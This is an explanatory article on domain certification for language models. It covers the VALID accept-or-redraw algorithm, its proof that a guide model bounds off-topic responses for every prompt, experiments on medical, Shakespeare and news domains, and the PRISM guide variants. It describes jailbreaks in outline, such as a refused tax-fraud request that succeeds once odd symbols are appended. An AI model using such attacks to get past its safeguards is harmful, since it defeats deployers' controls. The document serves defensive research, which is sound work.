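# Domain Certification for Language Models: The VALID Algorithm and Its Provable Bounds

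## What problem does domain certification address?

Domain certification is a mathematical guarantee for language models that have one permitted subject. It limits the probability that such a model gives a particular off-topic response, whatever the user types. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea along with VALID, an algorithm that pairs a capable general model with a much smaller one trained only on the permitted subject. The system releases a response only if the small model also gives it a high enough probability.

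### A chatbot that should stay on topic

Organizations that want a chatbot for a narrow job usually adapt a general model, since this tends to give the best results. But the general model learned from a large part of the web, and much of what it learned has nothing to do with the job. Emde and colleagues give the example of a health service, such as Britain's NHS, that offers citizens a chatbot for simple health questions. A user asks for help with tax fraud, and the chatbot refuses. When the user repeats the request with a string of odd symbols at the end, the chatbot responds with a five-point plan.

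The health service has several reasons to mind. Every answer costs money to compute, so people who use the chatbot as a free general assistant add to the service's bill. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Emde, Arvind and colleagues (2024) mention a shopping chatbot that people used to write code. The service may also have a legal duty to validate and verify the chatbot, which is hard, perhaps impossible, if the chatbot will talk about anything. And someone may want to embarrass the service by getting a harmful answer from the chatbot and publishing it.

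The paper's example of reputational harm is a meal-planning app that drew wide press coverage in 2023 because it suggested toxic recipes when given toxic ingredients. The example is slightly awkward because a meal planner is supposed to produce recipes, so limiting its subject matter might not have stopped a bad one. The tax-fraud case fits the method better because its subject is outside the intended domain.

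In this setting, an attacker is anyone who chooses a prompt to get a coherent response outside the permitted subject. The response must be coherent because gibberish is useless to the attacker.

### How a model gives a response a probability

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary can be large; Emde and colleagues use one with about 256,000 entries in two of their three experiments. The user's prompt, written x, and the model's response, written y, are both sequences of tokens.

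To write a response, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore lead to different responses on different occasions. The probability of one exact response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in light of the prompt and the tokens before it. For a response of three tokens,

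L(y|x) = l(y₁|x) × l(y₂|x, y₁) × l(y₃|x, y₁, y₂),

where l is the model's probability for a single next token and L its probability for the whole response. Longer responses just add factors.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Even a model that gives each of 100 successive tokens a probability of 0.9 produces that exact text only about 3 times in 100,000. Tiny probabilities are therefore normal for whole responses, and a small bound in a certificate is impressive only compared with the probability the model would have given the same response without the certificate.

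The probabilities also rarely reach zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that training can make harmful outputs extremely unlikely, but some small chance of them nearly always remains. For a model that draws its words at random, a realistic guarantee therefore limits the probability of an unwanted output to a number close to zero, rather than ruling it out.

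### Tested guardrails and certificates

Developers already guard models by training them on human preferences to refuse certain requests, and by adding separate classifiers, such as Llama Guard, that sort a chatbot's inputs and outputs into categories of unsafe content. The evidence that these guardrails work comes from testing them against known attacks. Attackers then look for new ones, known as jailbreaks, and Emde and colleagues note that many guardrails have been broken soon after deployment. The paper's project page calls this cycle a "cat-and-mouse game". Strings like the one in the tax-fraud example are especially troublesome because a single string can work with many different requests and users can share it.

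Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher, described the weakness of testing in August 2024 in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, where he calls such tests "spot checks". A test can reveal bad behavior for the developer to fix, but a system that passes may still be dangerous, since conditions in use can differ from those in the test and attackers may try things the testers did not think of.

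A certificate is a proof that some limit holds for every input in a class. Its value to a deployer depends on the class. Researchers have used "certificate" and similar terms for several quite different guarantees, most of which do not cover every prompt.

Nazeri and colleagues study the chance that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. A standard statistical way to bound this chance is to draw many responses, count the harmful ones and compute a confidence interval. By the formula they give, even if none of 1,000 responses is harmful, the upper limit is still about 0.5 percent at 99 percent confidence. That limit applies only to the prompt tested. If a user adds a string of symbols, the result is a different prompt, which the limit does not cover.

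Sampling the attacks as well as the responses widens the class somewhat. *Lumos* (2025) bases its bounds for each prompt on 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the certified lower limit on safe behavior ranged from 0 to 0.68 across ten prompts. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) gives a guarantee for a guardrail in which one language model screens for attacks. The guarantee holds as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. A change in the mix of attacks or in the user population can void it, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the guardrail. Guarantees like these are useful for estimating risk under known conditions, but an attacker can deliberately choose prompts that the sample missed.

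Some earlier certificates cover deliberate attacks, but only those close to a given input. For example, Emde and colleagues mention a 2024 framework by Kumar and colleagues that defends against changes to a small number of tokens in a particular input. Domain certification sets a limit that holds for every token sequence a user could enter, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This breadth requires a compromise in what the certificate limits.

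### Where the idea came from

In a 2024 post, Bengio asked whether powerful AI systems could be designed to be provably unlikely to take a harmful action. In the paper behind the post, later published as *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider an upper bound on the probability of breaking a safety rule. The system would recalculate this bound in each situation, by looking for cautious but plausible hypotheses about the world, and reject actions that look too risky. This is much more ambitious than keeping a chatbot on its subject. Emde and colleagues cite Bengio's call as a reason for wanting provable bounds, and their project page opens with his question. But their technical work starts from a 2023 method by Vyas, Kakade and Barak for keeping generative models from reproducing copyrighted work.

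The first version of the paper appeared at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on socially responsible language modelling. Its running example was a tax-advice chatbot for the government of Atlantis. The full paper followed at ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, in Singapore in April 2025. The nine authors come from the University of Oxford, the Vienna University of Technology and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, but the printed conference version lists only eight. Emde and colleagues explain in its acknowledgements that they left out Bernard Ghanem of KAUST by mistake and that the conference chairs turned down their appeal to add him.

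### What counts as off-topic

Limiting off-topic responses first requires defining them. Emde and colleagues divide the set S of all possible token sequences into three parts. The target domain, or T-set, contains the responses that the deployer wants, such as everything that could sensibly occur in answers to health questions. The forbidden set, F, contains responses outside the target domain that the deployer wants to prevent. The remaining sequences are off-topic but harmless, mostly meaningless strings of tokens, and the certificate does not cover them.

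Drawing the edge of the T-set is fairly natural, since the deployer knows what the chatbot is for. The edge of F takes more judgment. The authors suggest two questions to ask about an off-topic response. Would an attacker have a motive to obtain it? Could it harm users, the deployer or anyone else? If both answers are no, the deployer can leave it out of F. They work through three responses that a medical chatbot might give:

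| Response | Motive to obtain it? | Possible harm? | In F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sky is blue", repeated several times | Hardly any | None | No |
| An easy recipe for tax fraud | Strong | To society and government | Yes |
| A love poem | Many users may ask for one | Load and cost for the deployer | The deployer's choice |

The love poem is harmless, so a filter for harmful content would let it through. It may belong in F only because poems are popular and this deployer would have to pay for generating them. On a greeting-card site, the same poem would belong in T. F therefore depends on the deployer's purpose as well as the text, and two deployers of the same model can reasonably define it differently. Emde and colleagues offer the two questions as practical guidance, not as universal rules.

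Leaving the harmless remainder out of F is also practical. If F included every meaningless string, a deployer would put effort into certifying against outputs that no one wants, and a single string with a loose limit could weaken the guarantee for the whole set.

### Atomic and domain certificates

The basic building block concerns a single response. A model has an *atomic certificate* for a response y, with limit ε_y, if

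L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x in S.

This definition means that no prompt can raise the model's probability of producing exactly the response y above ε_y. It applies to any language model, but in this work the certified system M is the one that gets a useful certificate. M consists of the main model L, the small guide model G and the test between them, so its certificate bounds M(y|x) instead of L(y|x).

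Every model has an atomic certificate with ε_y = 1, because no probability exceeds 1. That certificate is worthless, but Emde and colleagues know of no better one for a general-purpose model. A better one would be hard to get because a user can ask a model that follows instructions to repeat a given sentence word for word. For a short, harmless sentence, the probability of success is probably close to 1. Proving a smaller ε_y would mean ruling out every such prompt.

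The deployer wants the limit ε_y to be as small as possible for responses in F, but large for responses in T so that it does not block correct answers. A method that lowered all limits equally would make the chatbot very safe, but it would hardly ever answer.

The *domain certificate* extends the limit from one response to the forbidden set. A model has a domain certificate with limit ε for F if

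L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x in S and every response y in F.

A domain certificate with limit ε is the same as an atomic certificate for each member of the forbidden set F, with no ε_y above ε. The smallest valid ε is therefore the largest of the atomic limits. For example, if F contained only three responses, with limits of one, two and five in a million, the domain certificate would be five in a million.

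### Why a maximum and not a sum

Most deployers would instead ask for the probability that the chatbot gives *any* forbidden response. For a given prompt, that is the sum of L(y|x) over all y in F, which is at most the sum of all the ε_y. In the example with three responses, the sum is eight in a million. Emde and colleagues write down this sum but don't pursue it, for two reasons. First, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. With 256,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁵⁴ sequences of only ten tokens. Second, even unlimited computing power would not be enough, because nobody has a precise description of F to sum over.

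A maximum is easier to estimate from examples. In practice, the authors collect a finite sample of forbidden responses, the test forbidden set D_F, compute an atomic limit for each and report the largest. This value is a proven bound for the responses in D_F but only an estimate for the rest of F. The estimate can err only by being too optimistic, because a forbidden response outside the sample may have a looser limit than any inside it.

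Nazeri and colleagues also face too many possibilities to check, but they handle the problem differently. They treat all possible responses to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token, explore the branches where harmful text is most likely, and add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. The sum is a firm lower limit on the total probability of harm for that one prompt. Emde and colleagues' guarantee covers all prompts but does not limit this total.

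The formal definition of domain certification in the 2025 paper limits the probability of each forbidden response separately. Even if each limit is one in a million, the chance of getting any one of the forbidden responses can be far larger. The paper's plain-language definition makes this easy to miss. It calls a model domain-certified when there is an upper limit on the probability of "an output outside its designated target domain", which most people would take to mean any such output.

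## How does VALID work, and why does its bound hold for every prompt?

VALID, short for Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal, gives a system an atomic certificate for every possible response. It leaves the main model L unchanged and checks each response against the guide model G. It doesn't need a list of banned topics or examples of attacks.

### The algorithm

The deployer trains G from scratch, then chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of tries T. For each prompt x, the system goes through these steps:

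1. L generates a response y at random, in the usual way.
2. The system counts the tokens in y, a number written N, and computes L(y|x) and G(y).
3. If log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ k × N, the system releases y to the user.
4. Otherwise it discards y and returns to step 1. After T rejected responses it abstains, and the user gets a refusal.

A base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so a ratio of 8 has a logarithm of 3. With k = 2, the test allows two doublings per token, so L may give the tokens of y, on geometric average, up to four times the probability that G gives them. Emde and colleagues write "log" without naming a base, but the powers of two in their theorem require base 2.

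An ordinary answer to a health question is fairly likely under both models, so the ratio stays moderate. A prompt can make a plan for tax fraud likely under L, but G's training text contained nothing like it, so G gives the plan a tiny probability and the ratio is very large.

### Why G scores the response without the prompt

L(y|x) depends on the prompt, which the attacker controls, and G(y) does not. If G also took x as input, a request to repeat a sentence word for word could raise that sentence's probability under both models, and the ratio might stay small enough to pass. Without the prompt, G gives a particular tax-fraud plan the same tiny score whatever the user typed. An attacker can still influence which response L proposes, but cannot change G's score for that response.

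The drawback is that G scores y without the prompt. Its score can't reflect whether y answers the question, and good answers get lower scores than they would if G were also given the question.

### Why the threshold grows with length

Each token multiplies the ratio of L to G by a factor, so the logarithm of the ratio tends to grow in proportion to the response's length. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with made-up numbers. If every token in an in-domain response has probability 0.1 under L and 0.05 under G, the ratio doubles with each token, which adds 1 to its base-2 logarithm. In an out-of-domain response, where the probabilities are 0.1 under L and 0.01 under G, each token adds about 3.3.

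If the system compared the total with a fixed threshold of 20, it would reject the in-domain response at 21 tokens or more and accept the out-of-domain response at six tokens or fewer. A threshold of 2 × N classifies both correctly at every length, as would k × N for any k between 1 and 3.3.

### The proof

The claim, Theorem 1 in the paper, is that for every prompt x and every response y of N tokens,

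M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y),

where M is the certified system as a whole. The proof takes one prompt and one response at a time. For such a pair, L(y|x), G(y) and N are fixed numbers, so y either passes the test every time L proposes it or fails every time.

If y fails, the system never releases it in reply to x. Then M(y|x) = 0, which is below any limit.

If y passes, then log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN. Undoing the logarithm and multiplying both sides by G(y) gives

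L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

Acceptance therefore implies a limit on how likely L was to propose y in the first place.

It remains to account for the repeated tries. The system releases y on a particular try only if it has rejected all the earlier draws and L then generates y. The chance of having rejected the earlier draws is at most 1, and the chance that a fresh draw is y is L(y|x). Each try therefore adds at most L(y|x) to the total, and T tries add at most T × L(y|x). Putting the two steps together,

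M(y|x) ≤ T × L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so the same bound holds for every prompt. This bound is the atomic certificate for y, and the largest such bound over the forbidden set is the domain certificate.

### What the proof assumes

The proof makes no assumption about how the user produced the prompt x, so the same bound holds whether x is an innocent question, a string of odd symbols, or the result of a long computer search by someone with a copy of both models.

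The proof also works for any G whose scores are never negative and do not depend on the prompt, even if they have nothing to do with language. If G gave every response a score of 1, the theorem would still hold, but every limit would be at least 1 and so would rule nothing out. If G gave every response a score of 0, every limit would be 0, but the system would never answer. G's quality matters only for whether the limits are low for forbidden responses and high for wanted ones.

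Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* that the bound is directly proportional to G(y), so they propose a family of better guides called PRISM. One variant, PRISM-BC, replaces G's probability with a classifier's score for the whole response. The argument above still holds if the score can't be negative.

For the bound to hold, the L(y|x) in the test must be the probability with which the system actually draws y. Deployers often adjust a model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of tokens more or less random. If the system generated text at one temperature and computed the test at another, acceptance would no longer limit the real chance of drawing y. The deployer can prevent this by using the same temperature for both.

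### The example in numbers

The paper's hypothetical probabilities give numerical bounds once the response length and settings are fixed. The table uses responses of N = 10 tokens and a threshold of k = 2.

| | In-domain response | Out-of-domain response |
|---|---|---|
| L(y\|x) | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| G(y) | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Log-ratio (threshold: 20) | 10 | 33.2 |
| Result of the test | Accepted | Rejected |
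| Limit with T = 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Limit with T = 5 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

L gives the two responses the same probability, so the difference comes entirely from G. The limit for the in-domain response is about a thousand times higher than L's probability for it, so a prompt could make the response more likely without exceeding the limit. For the out-of-domain response, the limit is almost 10,000 times lower than L's probability. Going from one try to five multiplies both limits by five but changes neither decision, because the same response to the same prompt always gets the same result. The extra tries help only if L generates a different response that passes.

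The limit also applies to good answers, which makes k hard to choose. Suppose a medical question has a nearly inevitable ten-token answer, and L gives each token a probability of 0.9. G, which doesn't see the question, gives each one 0.05. The ratio is 18 per token, or about 4.2 on the logarithmic scale, so the system rejects a correct answer because L's probability is too high relative to G's. Raising k to 4.2 would let the answer through, but it would also raise the limit for the out-of-domain response from 10⁻¹⁴ to roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸. That response, at 3.3 per token, would then pass too. Only a guide that separates in-domain from out-of-domain text more sharply would ease this trade-off.

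Length also affects the limits, even though the threshold allows for it. If g is the geometric average of G's token probabilities, the limit equals T × (2^k × g)^N. In the out-of-domain example, 2^k × g is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so with one try the limit is about 10⁻²⁸ for 20 such tokens and 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ for three. If g were 0.25 or more, the limit at k = 2 would be at least 1 and the certificate would be empty at any length.

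### Why a forbidden response passes only when it was unlikely

VALID can limit the chance of a response even though it tests the response only after L has written it. Emde and colleagues explain this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk" and three prompts: a question about what a cow drinks, a question about which animal drinks milk, and an instruction to repeat the sentence. L would presumably give the sentence its highest probability after the instruction, a lower one after the question about cows, and the lowest after the question about animals, because many animals drink milk.

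Suppose the sentence is off-topic for some chatbot. G's score and the length are the same for all three prompts, so the test compares each L(y|x) with the same ceiling. If the sentence fails after the question about cows, it must also fail after the instruction to repeat it, because L(y|x) is higher there. It might pass after the question about animals, but only if L was unlikely to produce it there.

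With one try, M(y|x) equals L(y|x) if L(y|x) is at or below the ceiling, and is zero otherwise. In the numerical example, if a prompt made L write the out-of-domain response nine times out of ten, the system would reject it every time. If a prompt lowered that probability to 10⁻¹⁵, the system would accept the response, but L would write it only about once in 10¹⁵ requests. Ordinary jailbreaks make an unwanted response likely, and VALID rejects the response because of that high probability. Like the certificates, this applies to each exact wording of a response separately.

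### How often the system abstains

For a given prompt, let φ be the chance that the system rejects a single draw. The draws are independent, so the chance of rejecting all T of them, and therefore of abstaining, is φ^T. The expected number of tries is

(1 − φ^T) / (1 − φ),

or simply T if φ = 1.

For an in-domain question with φ = 0.2, the system abstains 20 percent of the time if it gets one try. With T = 5, it abstains about 3 times in 10,000 and needs 1.25 tries on average. For an off-topic request with φ = 0.99 and the same T, it needs 4.9 tries on average and abstains 95 percent of the time. L has to write out each candidate before the system can test it, so abstaining can take more computation than answering, which is a drawback for a deployer who wanted the restriction partly to save money.

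The expression for the expected number of tries also gives the exact probability of any response that passes the test:

M(y|x) = L(y|x) × (1 − φ^T) / (1 − φ).

The chance of releasing y is the chance of drawing it on one try, multiplied by the average number of tries. That average is at most T, so the theorem's factor of T is the worst case, when the system rejects nearly everything. The paper's lemma for this formula wrongly gives the condition for passing as L(y|x) ≤ kG(y), but its proof correctly uses 2^(kN)G(y).

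Emde and colleagues note that redrawing brings no benefit at a temperature near zero, because L then produces almost the same response every time. The certificate would also lose its value. A model with no randomness gives its one response a probability of 1, and that response can pass only if its limit is at least 1.

### The copyright method behind VALID

Emde and colleagues took the accept-or-redraw scheme from a method for copyright protection. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) compare a generative model with a "safe" model that had no access to a protected work. Any similarity between the safe model's output and that work would be a coincidence, which copyright law allows. They call a model *k-near access-free* if, for each protected work, its output differs from that of the corresponding safe model by at most k bits on every prompt.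 When they measure the difference by the largest ratio of probabilities, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce a copy.

To get safe models with little computation, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two parts and train a model on each. If each protected work appears in only one part, at least one of the two models was trained without it. Their algorithm, CP-k, draws an output from a third model trained on all the data. It accepts the output only if the log-ratio of its probability under the third model to its probability under each of the other two is at most k. Otherwise it draws again.

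VALID keeps this loop but replaces the two safe models with one guide model that covers the permitted subject, and its threshold grows with length. Two further changes make the limit independent of the prompt.

The safe models in CP-k receive the prompt. If a user pastes in a protected text and asks for a copy, even the safe model would reproduce it, so the definition allows this. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable because nobody blames a word processor for copy and paste. The same exception would defeat domain certification, since a user could paste in any out-of-domain text and ask the model to repeat it.

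CP-k also has no cap on the number of draws. Its bound contains the factor 1/ν(x), where ν(x) is the chance of accepting a draw for prompt x, so the factor would be huge for a prompt that made almost every draw fail. VALID's exact factor, (1 − φ^T)/(1 − φ), approaches 1/ν(x) as T grows, because ν(x) = 1 − φ. Abstaining after T failed draws saves time, but it also keeps VALID's factor at or below T whatever the prompt, which is part of why the bound holds for every prompt.

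Later criticism of the copyright method applies only partly to VALID. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. Near access-freeness protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but it gives no guarantee against many prompts, or against one prompt built from a work's uncopyrightable ideas. VALID avoids the single-prompt problem because the prompt cannot change G's score. Many prompts remain a concern because the limit applies to each request separately.

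Vyas and colleagues also describe a smoother version of their algorithm. It accepts an output above the ceiling with a probability that falls as the ratio rises, instead of always rejecting it. Emde and colleagues suggest a similar rule for VALID as future work and say that it would give the same bound. With one try, M(y|x) would level off at the ceiling instead of dropping to zero, so the overconfident medical answer from the example would have some chance of being accepted.

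### Likelihood ratios and the Rényi divergence

VALID's test uses a likelihood ratio, which is also a standard tool for detecting text from outside a given domain. Statisticians have used such ratios to choose between two explanations of data since Neyman and Pearson's work in the 1930s. For language models, *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares the likelihood of a text under a model fine-tuned on a domain with its likelihood under the original pretrained model, which represents human language in general. For example, fine-tuning on legal documents should make legal text more probable, so the ratio can test whether a new document is a legal text.

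VALID uses a similar comparison, dividing the general model's probability for a response by the specialist's. In ordinary detection, the threshold only has to balance missed cases against false alarms. VALID's threshold also enters the proven bound as 2^(kN), so the threshold that sorts responses best may not make the bound small enough.

Emde and colleagues also describe the aim using the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another in the worst case. It is the logarithm of the largest ratio between an outcome's probability under the first distribution and its probability under the second. A divergence of at most k bits means that no outcome is more than 2^k times as likely under the first distribution as under the second. The measure uses the worst case because an average could hide the exceptions that an attacker looks for.

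The second distribution would ideally be an oracle, a source of in-domain text that never produces anything forbidden. If L stayed within any finite divergence of this oracle for every prompt, L would give each forbidden response a probability of exactly zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. No such oracle exists, so G takes its place. G gives forbidden text a small probability, so the resulting limits are small but not zero. VALID's allowance also grows with the length of the response. For N tokens, the log-ratio of M to G can be as large as kN + log₂T, so the certified system does not stay within one fixed divergence of G.

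Emde and colleagues prove that the divergence condition implies the certificates, but the reverse does not follow, so their project page is too strong in calling the two equivalent. A domain certificate does not restrict responses outside the forbidden set, and it allows forbidden responses a small probability, whereas the oracle would rule them out.

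## How tight are the bounds in experiments, and what do they cost?

Emde and colleagues measured in three domains how low VALID's limits are for forbidden responses and how often the system rejects good ones.

### The three test domains

| | Shakespeare | Computer-science news | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model L | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned | Gemma-2-2b, fine-tuned | Llama-3-8B |
| Size of guide G | 33.7 million parameters | 109.3 million | 184 million |
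| In-domain text | Shakespeare's plays | Computing articles from newsgroups | PubMedQA |
| Test forbidden set D_F | Film reviews, other standard test texts, an old Bible | The same texts, plus newsgroup articles on other subjects | Non-medical questions from SQuAD |

Gemma and Llama are openly available models from Google and Meta. The Shakespeare and news experiments cut each test text to 256 tokens and used the first half as the prompt and the second half as the response. The experiments included the Bible because its language is close to Shakespeare's.

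The medical setup is the closest to a real chatbot. It uses PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research with about 200,000 question-answer pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. G was trained from scratch on the training pairs, then trained further on L's answers to PubMedQA questions. This took about two hours on eight high-end graphics chips. The forbidden responses came from SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions whose answers are short passages from Wikipedia.

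The experiments use a version of SQuAD with medical categories removed, along with answers that could belong to either domain, such as "10 million people every year", which might describe a disease or a city's visitors. They also focus on answers of at least ten tokens, since modern chatbots rarely give shorter ones. These choices are reasonable, but they make the bounds look tighter, because short and ambiguous answers have the loosest bounds.

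### Limits on single responses

With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of in-domain responses, 95 percent of the forbidden responses in each of the three domains had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. This result is less impressive for the longer texts, because almost any specific response of 128 tokens is very unlikely.

A fairer measure is the constriction ratio, the certified limit for L divided by the certified limit for M. L has no useful certificate, so the experiments replace its limit with L(y|x), the probability L assigns to the response after the ordinary question from the dataset. An attacker could find a prompt that makes the response more likely, so this substitute understates how much VALID improves on L. In the medical setup, the median ratio for forbidden answers was about 10²⁴, and 99 percent of the ratios were above 10⁶. The medians for Shakespeare and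 the news were higher.

With one try, the ratio is L(y|x) / (2^(kN) × G(y)), which exceeds 1 exactly when the response fails VALID's test. A median of 10²⁴ means that a typical SQuAD answer exceeded the threshold by 24 orders of magnitude, so the system would never release it in response to that question. For any other prompt, the upper bound on the probability of releasing that answer is 10²⁴ times lower than the probability L gave it for the original question.

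A threshold of k = 5.35 best separated the two kinds of answer, rejecting 99 percent of the SQuAD answers and only 1 percent of the medical ones. The median constriction at this threshold was 10¹⁹.

These figures come from answers in the datasets, but in use VALID tests answers that L writes. When L answered the same questions, the separation was worse. At a false rejection rate of 10 percent, the median constriction was 10³³, but the lowest tenth of the ratios were at or below 10⁻⁸, so at least a tenth of the off-topic answers passed the test. At a false rejection rate of 1 percent, the median was 10⁻¹⁰, so more than half of them passed. The theorem still limits how likely each of those answers is, but VALID filtered by topic much less well on L's own answers than on those in the datasets.

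### Why the worst response sets the domain certificate

A deployer would normally start from an acceptable ε and look for the threshold that achieves it. With one try, k has to be low enough that

2^(kN) × G(y) ≤ ε for every y in D_F.

In the medical setup, Emde and colleagues reached a domain certificate of ε = 10⁻⁵ at a false rejection rate of 15 percent. Most atomic certificates were far smaller, below 10⁻¹⁰ at a lower rejection rate. The domain certificate is the largest atomic certificate in the set, so the many small ones do not lower it.

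Short answers are especially likely to have the highest limit, because the limit usually shrinks with each token. To tighten the certificate, the deployer must lower k until even the limits on these answers are low enough, and the lower k also applies to every medical answer.

Meaningless strings can cause the same problem. In the newsgroup data, the most probable strings were junk, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" repeated over and over. For that dataset, the paper reports the 99.99th percentile of likelihoods instead of the true maximum.

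The 15 percent also refers to PubMedQA's reference answers. On the plot for answers written by L, the lowest mark on the false rejection scale is 40 percent, so a meaningful certificate seems to require a considerably higher rate of false rejections for those answers.

### More tries and larger guides

Increasing the number of tries T from 1 to 5 roughly halved the false rejection rate for thresholds above 2, while the bound ε rose only fivefold.

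A larger guide did not always give a higher constriction. On answers written by L, medical guides with 27, 60 and 184 million parameters had median constrictions of 10²⁴, 10³⁵ and 10³³ at a false rejection rate of 10 percent. The smallest guide was clearly the worst, but the middle one did slightly better than the largest, perhaps because the largest had begun to memorize its limited training data. The largest did give the best domain certificates.

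A deployer might consider using a small specialist model alone because it is so safe. Emde and colleagues tested how well one performs on an artificial task, sorting sequences of numbers. A small model trained only on sorting produced valid sequences about 60 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for a general model. The general model was larger and had four times as much training data, so the comparison is better evidence of the drawbacks of a small specialist than of specialization itself.

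### Certified benchmarks

A false rejection rate doesn't show whether the rejected answers were correct. Emde and colleagues therefore devised a certified benchmark with a two-part test for each question. For example, one PubMedQA item asks whether Fournier's gangrene is still dangerous. L chooses yes, no or maybe. Separately, VALID tests the reference answer, a full sentence explaining that the condition remains a surgical emergency. The item counts toward the score only if L chose correctly and VALID accepted the reference answer at the threshold needed for ε.

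Without a certificate, L scored 73.4 percent. The score fell to 66.7 percent at ε = 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7 percent at 10⁻¹⁰. About a third of the items that L answered correctly are lost at 10⁻¹⁰, although Emde and colleagues' project page describes the model at that setting as still free enough to answer medical questions correctly. The benchmark measures whether the certified system would permit a good answer that someone else wrote, without requiring it to write one. Such answers appear to be easier for VALID to permit than L's own.

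The results were much weaker on a second benchmark, MMLU-Med. It consists of the medical and related subjects, including chemistry and psychology, from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The score was 37.1 percent at ε = 1 and 14.1 percent at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. The system was therefore rejecting many correct answers even at ε = 1, where the certificate rules nothing out. With a looser threshold, at which the median constriction was still 10⁵, the score was 65 percent.

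These MMLU figures replace erroneous ones in an earlier version of the paper. The paper attributes the low scores to a shift in the data: many MMLU answers look like PubMedQA to the guide, but a long tail looks more like SQuAD. It expects that training G on exam-style answers would help. A deployer's guide trained on one kind of medical text may therefore reject another kind, even though both belong in the T-set.

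### PRISM: starting from a pretrained guide

A guide trained from scratch learns only from its narrow training data. In PRISM, Zhang and colleagues instead start from Llama-3.2-1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, and adapt it to the domain. Without this adaptation, the model rejected only about 20 percent of forbidden answers, because a general model also assigns high probability to off-topic text.

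PRISM therefore fine-tunes the guide on 20,000 medical pairs from PubMedQA and about as many forbidden ones from SQuAD, from ShareGPT (real conversations with ChatGPT) and from Magpie (synthetic conversations written by a Llama model). It therefore lacks one advantage of VALID, which needs no forbidden examples for training. Zhang and colleagues argue that off-topic text is easy to collect, since almost any general chat dataset will do.

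The experiments compare four training losses. Below, E_T and E_F are averages over permitted and forbidden examples, and R is a fixed reference model used to keep G close to its starting point.

- PRISM-GA, for gradient ascent, minimizes −E_T[log G(y)] + E_F[log G(y)]. Training raises the probability of medical answers and lowers that of forbidden ones, with no floor.
- PRISM-NPO, for negative preference optimization, keeps the term for medical answers but replaces the other with (2/β) × E_F[log(1 + (G(y)/R(y))^β)]. This term approaches zero once G(y) is far below R(y), so the downward pressure fades. The setting β controls how strongly R restrains the guide.
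- PRISM-DPO, for direct preference optimization, takes pairs of one permitted answer y₁ and one forbidden answer y₂. It minimizes the average of −log σ(β log[G(y₁)/R(y₁)] − β log[G(y₂)/R(y₂)]), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two answers matters.
- PRISM-BC, for binary classification, gives up token probabilities. The guide produces one score s(y) for the whole answer, and training pushes σ(s(y)) towards 1 for permitted answers and towards 0 for forbidden ones.

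### How PRISM performed

The table compares the four variants with the guide that Emde and colleagues trained on all 200,000 medical pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured the false rejection rates at thresholds they chose to balance the two kinds of error, and every guide in the table rejected at least 90 percent of the forbidden answers. L scored 72.5 percent on PubMedQA without a certificate.

| Guide | False rejections, reference answers | False rejections, answers written by L | Certified PubMedQA, ε = 10⁻⁵ | Certified PubMedQA, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
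|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 2.7% | 9.4% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 1.6% | 3.1% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-NPO | 1.2% | 3.3% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM-DPO | 1.6% | 5.8% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM-BC | 0.1% | 8.6% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

PRISM-BC loses almost no performance on the certified benchmark, but the benchmark uses reference answers, on which it rarely makes mistakes. It wrongly rejected 8.6 percent of answers written by L, only slightly fewer than VALID. PRISM-GA was more reliable on those answers.

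PRISM-GA also had by far the largest median log constriction on reference answers, about 15,000, against 155 for VALID and 48 for PRISM-DPO. A loss with no lower limit produces such numbers, which have no practical meaning beyond some point. Weakening the reference model's influence on PRISM-DPO raised its median log constriction to 892, which supports the paper's view that the reference model makes tight bounds harder to achieve.

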